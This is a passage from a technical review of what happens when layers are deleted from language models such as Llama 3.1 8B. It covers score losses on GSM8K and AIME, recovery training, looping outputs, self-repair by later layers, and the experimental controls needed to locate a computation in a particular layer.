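Deleting layers chosen by block influence cut the model's GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9% before any recovery training. Shrestha and colleagues then tried to restore the score under favourable conditions. They had the intact model write eight solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and fine-tuned all of the shortened model's weights on them. This raised the score to 51.5%.

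A higher score is possible, though, since the model trained on Dolci with the method that takes less compute reached 60.1% on GSM8K. Training on so few distinct problems may have led to overfitting, or the deletion may have damaged general abilities that broader data repairs better. The experiment shows that modest training doesn't fully restore the model's maths, but the team doesn't claim that full recovery is impossible.

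Some of the remaining damage is to arithmetic itself. On the short sums with one-digit answers, the Llama model got about 50% right after recovery training, compared with 60% before the deletion.

### Half the layers

Sreenivas and colleagues went much further, removing 16 layers from the base model and training the rest on 94 billion tokens. They used distillation, in which the shortened model is trained to match the intact model's probabilities for the next token. Since they didn't have Meta's training data, they first fine-tuned the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data to make it a better teacher.

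They also made a second model that kept all 32 layers but had narrower vectors and MLPs. Both models, which NVIDIA released as Minitron, have 4.5 billion parameters. The table shows their scores in per cent. "Aligned" scores are for models trained further to follow instructions, which for the original model means Meta's Instruct version.

| Test | Original | 16 layers | 32 narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
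| MMLU, base | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag, base | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K, base | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| MMLU, aligned | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K, aligned | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval, aligned | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |

The two base Minitron models are the same size and had the same amount of training, so the large gap between them on GSM8K must come from what NVIDIA removed. Depth seems to matter more for maths than for factual questions. The comparison may be a little unfair to the shallower model, because Sreenivas and colleagues trained it to match only the teacher's final output. NVIDIA's earlier paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends also matching the teacher's intermediate vectors when a model has lost many layers.

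Shrestha and colleagues tested the public, unaligned version of the 16-layer Minitron model. After they fine-tuned it on the intact model's answers to Dolci, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. It also remained poor at the short sums. The original base model scores 58% on these, and the model scored 13% after the deletion. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron differs from their own models in the number of missing layers, how those layers were chosen, the data and the training.

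They also describe Minitron's 23.9% as 49.2% of the original performance, but they calculate this from the base model's 48.6%. They compare their own shortened models with Instruct's 79.3%, and Minitron's score is only 30% of that.

NVIDIA reached 71.1% from the same starting point with several more stages of training: fine-tuning on maths and code, fine-tuning on instructions, and two rounds of preference optimisation. A model with half its layers removed can therefore still solve most of the GSM8K problems that the original can. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this result and conclude that such recovery may need curated data and longer training than is practical for most users.

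Whichever way NVIDIA numbered the layers, the deleted band included layer 18, whose MLP does much of the original model's addition. The aligned Minitron must add using the remaining layers. It may have learned a new way to add in a single pass, or it may write out smaller steps, but no published experiment seems to have tested which. Locating addition in the original model therefore doesn't tell us which layers a retrained model needs for it.

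### Longer reasoning

Grade-school problems need only a few steps. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. The second model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training in long reasoning. One of their tests was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

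The team varied the number of tokens a model could use for reasoning from 512 to 8,192. An intact model solves more problems when it can write more. Qwen3-8B still did so with one layer missing, but with two or three missing, its accuracy fell sharply and longer reasoning hardly helped. Its MMLU score, by contrast, declined only gradually as layers were removed. Removing a single layer seriously harmed s1.1-7B.

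Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples helped most when two or three layers had been deleted, but the fine-tuned models still fell further behind the intact model as they generated more text. Wang and colleagues note that retraining at a much larger scale might work better, which would fit NVIDIA's experience.

The AIME scores are rough because they come from 30 problems with three runs each, and neither model is a Llama. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be the natural model for repeating the experiment, since it has Llama-3.1-8B's layers and reasons at length. Until someone tries this, the safest conclusion is that a Llama with a good GSM8K score after a deletion may still have lost the ability to do longer reasoning.

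### How the outputs fail

The most visible failure is repetition. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, 30% of responses looped before any deletion and 83% after the layer with the lowest block influence was deleted. In Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 10% to 40% with one layer deleted and to 100% with two. One response kept repeating "17 divides 83521-17". A method that merges neighbouring layers instead of deleting them did not increase looping in Qwen3-8B.

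Suppressing the loops didn't restore the reasoning. With one layer missing from Qwen3-8B, penalising the model for reusing tokens lowered its AIME accuracy from 48% to 12%. Fine-tuning removed almost all the loops, but the reasoning was often still wrong.

For example, the problem about 17 is to find the smallest prime $p$ whose square divides $n^4+1$ for some whole number $n$, and then the smallest such $n$. The prime is 17 and the answer is 110. Before fine-tuning, the shortened model found 17 and then got stuck. After fine-tuning, it settled on 11 and tried $n=5$, which gives $5^4+1=626$. It calculated the remainder of 626 divided by 121 as 120 instead of 21, then gave 5 as its answer even though by its own calculation 121 doesn't divide 626. Judged by a count of repeated phrases, this response would be an improvement.

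Shrestha and colleagues show a shortened model's program for finding how many elements of a list must change to make it read the same in both directions. The program correctly compares the first element with the last and works inwards, but it won't run because one index reads `arr[n - 1 - i)`, with a round bracket instead of a square one. Such errors, along with undefined variables, persisted after recovery training in all the model families they examined, including Minitron. These errors were more common on MBPP+, where the model writes a program from a description in words, than on HumanEval+, which supplies the opening lines. That may be one reason why Llama, with eight layers missing, kept 63% of its HumanEval+ score but only 39% of its MBPP+ score.

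## What the remaining layers do when one is missing

Deleting a layer changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, so each of them adds something different from usual. The end result may be a low test score or a looping answer. If $r_k$ is what layer $k$ normally adds and $r'_k$ is what it adds after the deletion, the differences $r'_k - r_k$ show how the damage spreads and where other layers compensate for it.

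### Following a deletion through the model

Csordás and colleagues measured these differences in three steps:

1. They ran a text through the intact model and recorded the residual stream after every layer.
2. They ran the same text again but skipped layer $s$, so that $h_{s+1} = h_s$, and recorded the stream again.
3. For every later layer $k$, they compared what it added in the two runs:

$$\frac{\|r_k - r'_k\|}{\|r_k\|}$$

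They took the largest value of this ratio across all tokens and texts, because a late layer might matter only rarely, when a problem needs it. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed, $\|y - y'\|$. By default, they used ten random problems from GSM8K.

A layer has a ratio of 1 if its output keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees, so a ratio of 1 doesn't necessarily mean the output was completely destroyed. Because only the maximum counts, one unusual token can set the value for the whole sample.

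In another version of the experiment, they picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured only the tokens after it. Damage can reach those later tokens only through attention. Most of the main figures are for the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, with some results for the 8B model in an appendix:

| Measurement | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a layer's output relative to the stream | Drops sharply near the middle, except in the last few layers | Same |
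| Effect of skipping a second-half layer on later layers, all tokens | Not reported | Weak |
| Effect on output probabilities, all tokens | Not reported | About as strong as for earlier layers |
| Effect on later layers, later tokens only | Weaker than for first-half layers | Almost none, apart from a few layers at the top |
| Effect on output probabilities, later tokens only | Weaker than for first-half layers | Minimal |

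Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the first half gather information and build on one another's output, while layers in the second half make largely independent adjustments to the prediction for the current token. In the only instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 they tested, the 70B, all layers had somewhat more influence on later predictions, but the contrast between the two halves remained.

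For the 8B model, the claim that late layers still matter for the current prediction needs other support. Some comes from the blog post *When Less is More*, where deleting layer 28 raised perplexity slightly more than deleting layer 15.

The weak effect on later tokens is partly built into the architecture. Attention in layer $k$ reads the other tokens' vectors as they enter layer $k$, so nothing that layer 31, the last layer, adds at one token can reach another. Layer 30 can reach other tokens only through layer 31. But this can't explain a drop that occurs halfway up the layers. The experiment also keeps the text fixed, so it leaves out an effect that late layers have when a model writes its own text, where they can change the next word and every later token then depends on that word.

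Csordás and colleagues also looked for layers that directly use one another's output. They removed layer $s$'s contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread further. (The printed formula subtracts $h_s$, the whole stream, but the description says they remove only the layer's contribution.) In Llama 3.1 8B, as in the larger models, the pairs of layers with strong links weren't always close together. A researcher who checks only the next layer or two could therefore miss the layer that a deletion affects most.

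### Why late layers change the stream less

Each sublayer adds to a stream that is already longer than the one before it. Suppose that every sublayer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The input to layer $l$ is then a sum of about $2l$ such vectors, with a length of about $\sqrt{2l}$. Layer $l$ adds two more, with a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, so its contribution relative to the stream is

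$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2l}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

This gives 0.5 at layer 4, 0.25 at layer 16 and 0.18 at layer 31. The decline is gradual, so it can't explain the sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, which must come from something the model learned in training.

A long residual stream also protects late layers from disturbance, because removing a vector of a given length changes the stream's direction less. Consistent with this, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that as the stream's variance grows with depth, a small change in a layer's input increasingly passes straight through, with little response from the layer. By the paper's measure of usefulness, 14 layers in a 32-layer model had low effectiveness.

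So late layers have little influence on one another partly because their contributions are small, not necessarily because they do unrelated work. A small contribution can still matter if the output matrix responds strongly to its direction.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

A transformer has no loops, so within one pass, a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen deeper in the model. For example, the model would have to identify a book's author before it could name the author's birthplace in the same pass. We might therefore expect questions with more steps to rely more on late layers.

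To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A layer's importance here is the effect that skipping it has on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, so if only layers 4 and 12 had any effect, and their effects were equal, it would be 8. The team used 20 examples for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions, and 20 for each difficulty level of the MATH problems. The score didn't rise with the number of steps or the difficulty level in either the 70B or the 8B model.

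The team's token-erasure experiment on the 8B model supports the same conclusion. All the numbers in a sum stopped mattering at about the middle layer, whereas the numbers needed last should have mattered for longest if the model worked through the sum in order. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, though erasing its tokens in the second half of the layers also had little effect. The team concludes that these models process every problem to a fixed depth.

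I don't think the 8B results support so strong a claim. Once attention has copied the numbers to the last token, erasing the originals has no effect, no matter how much calculation remains. The depth score has a similar limitation, because it ignores whatever a late layer does for the current token. Feucht and colleagues found that for "six months after August", the MLP of layer 18 produces 14 and later layers turn it into February. That is a two-step computation in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B, and neither measurement is designed to detect it. A harder MATH problem with a written solution may also need more tokens without needing more layers per token.

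Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen-2.5 models and reached largely the same conclusions. They used HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024 as easy, medium and hard tasks. One of their measures is the layer at which the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. On all three tasks, this was layer 23 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B and layer 24 in the version DeepSeek trained for long reasoning. The DeepSeek version's better reasoning seems to come from writing more steps rather than using more layers per token.

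Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are rough. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the same rule gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME and layer 1 on GSM8K. Another measure is based on whether layers erase or strengthen what is already in the stream. It puts the Math model's transition at layer 16 on HellaSwag and layer 11 on GSM8K.

A fixed depth may also result from how these models were trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports higher depth scores for 1.7B models that started with fewer layers and had more added during training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of the calculation used deeper layers, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem made little difference.

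### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a component, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 Small, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". After they removed the attention heads that help predict "Mary", other heads contributed more to the prediction.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour when they removed whole attention sublayers from DeepMind's 7B Chinchilla model. They compared two measures of importance. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score through the output matrix. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the component is removed and everything after it responds. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though they had expected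 it to be at least as large because a removal might also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top token, lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text, and measured self-repair as

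$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair appeared in experiments on several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a useful head even raised the correct token's score.

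Part of it requires no response from any other component. Removing an output usually shortens the final residual stream, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number $S'$ instead of $S$ and scales up everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

With a score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

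Another mechanism is that later components stop counteracting the missing one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3. When the main name-supplying heads in GPT-2 Small are removed, two heads that normally counteract them account for 39% of the self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023).

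### Backups or released brakes?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works by releasing an opposition that was there all along. They gave models pairs of true and false statements, found the neurons that carried most of the verdict, and varied those neurons' signal gradually. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is halfway between the true and false values, and at −1 it is reversed. A backup that switches on after a loss should stay flat and then jump. A standing opposition should give a straight line:

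$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is what a later component contributes to the right verdict. With $\text{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.2$, the component contributes −0.1 in the intact model, which lowers support for the verdict, and 0.3 when the signal is reversed, which raises it. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the doses in between fairly well. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 18 accounted for 53% of the verdict.

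The straight lines are good evidence against a switch for these components. But Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, tested one kind of question, and claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1. Deleting a whole layer is a much larger disturbance, and the model could respond to it differently.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on Llama 3.1 8B in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. On about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, they found that neighbouring layers tend to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the model. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, as a deletion does, the cosine between the missing vector and the next layer's output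 became positive, most clearly in early layers.

If the next layer merely stopped opposing the deleted layer, that cosine would normally rise only to about zero. A positive value means that the next layer adds some of what is missing, perhaps because it reads the same earlier information as the deleted layer and can produce some of the same features. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing the output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the effect may have little to do with how the layers ordinarily correct one another.

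Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-supplying heads and split the outcome into parts that add up exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution removed, and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. The other terms are the repair from reduced suppression ($R$), from all remaining heads and MLPs ($B$), and from the final normalisation ($N$). With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from the remaining heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalisation.

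Among Pythia models compared at an equal loss of 0.5, the 410-million-parameter model made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the 12B model was still left with a loss of 0.38. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves like the larger Pythia models, self-repair can't be the main reason it tolerates losing most single layers. A simpler reason would be that those layers add little, or that several of them normally add the same thing. But this experiment removed a few heads and tested only one kind of sentence, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a whole layer is removed.

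### Why damage doesn't give a location

If deleting a layer ruins the model's performance on a task, the model depends on something that layer adds. The layer may perform the task itself, but there are other explanations. The examples below are invented.

Deleting a layer can give later layers unfamiliar inputs. In a hypothetical model, layer 10 adds 3 to one number in the residual stream, whatever the text is, and an earlier layer adds 2 to the same number if the subject is plural. Layer 20 predicts a plural verb if the total is above 4. The total is normally 5 for plural subjects and 3 for singular ones. Without layer 10 it is 2 and 0, so layer 20 always predicts a singular verb. This makes it look as though layer 10 recognises plurals, when it only adds a constant. The massive activations from layer 1 may be a real case of this.

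When the model reads "Anna's code is 4. Ben's code is 9. Anna's code is", layer 6 links the 4 to Anna's name, and layer 12 copies the 4 to the last token. Deleting layer 12 ruins the answer, even though that layer only moves the number.

**Hidden contributions.** Layer 14 adds 3 to the right answer's score. Layer 17 adds 3 only if the answer isn't already in the residual stream. Deleting layer 14 alone doesn't lower the score, because layer 17 then adds the missing 3. Deleting layer 17 alone doesn't lower it either, since layer 17 adds nothing when layer 14 is present. A table of single deletions would therefore make both layers look unimportant, even though layer 14 adds the full 3 in the intact model and deleting both layers would lower the score by 3.

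Lad and colleagues' four-stage account of language models includes overlapping paths, which would hide contributions in much the same way. Later layers also partly undid Henry's directional ablations, so this affects interventions smaller than deleting a layer too.

Even an intervention that restores information may not identify the best place to edit a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restores the clean vectors at chosen layers. Researchers had assumed that the model stores the fact in the layers where this brings back the right answer. If so, editing the fact should work best in those layers.

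In the paper, the choice of layer and the tracing result together explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone. Editing five layers at once, to match the number of vectors that tracing restores, didn't make the tracing result a better predictor. Even for an editing task that used the same noisy subject as tracing, adding the tracing result explained only another 3% of the variation.

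This is stronger evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit than against tracing itself. An edit can work anywhere that later layers will use the new information, including in layers unrelated to the original fact. Henry's pilot on concept directions also found no advantage in ablating at the layer with the highest separation.

### Controls that would support a location

Deleting layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B ruins the model's arithmetic. The layer seems to bring one of the numbers to the last token, but this leaves open whether it also does the calculation.

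A researcher first has to separate the damage caused by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs from the loss of the missing layer's own computation. One could replace the layer's output with its average over many sums, which is called mean ablation, or with its output on another text. Rushing and Nanda recommend against using zeros because of the damage from unfamiliar inputs. They also suggest holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching, which changes the input to one later component and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If accuracy returns when the average is used, the model didn't need the layer's response to the particular numbers.

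A comparison task could separate moving numbers from calculating with them. To answer "What is the second number in 7 + 5?", the model has to move a number to the last token but doesn't have to add. If deleting layer 15 damages this task as badly as it damages addition, the layer's main role is probably moving numbers. The two tasks should use the same numbers and have similar scores before the deletion, or the harder one will look more dependent on the layer.

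Restoring information is a useful complement to deleting layers. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied answers that changed when a question was paraphrased. Patching recovered 43 of 60 such answers in Llama-3-8B, three in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. But a patched vector can contain everything that earlier layers computed. A better test for layer 15 would be to delete it and restore only the directions that carry the missing number. If the model could then add again, it wouldn't need any calculation from layer 15.

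To look for backups, the researcher could record how the outputs of later layers change when layer 15 is deleted, then delete layer 15 together with each layer whose contribution grew. A much larger loss than expected from deleting the layers separately would suggest a backup. The researcher would still need to show what the layer does in the intact model, as Feucht and colleagues did for addition in the MLP of layer 18.
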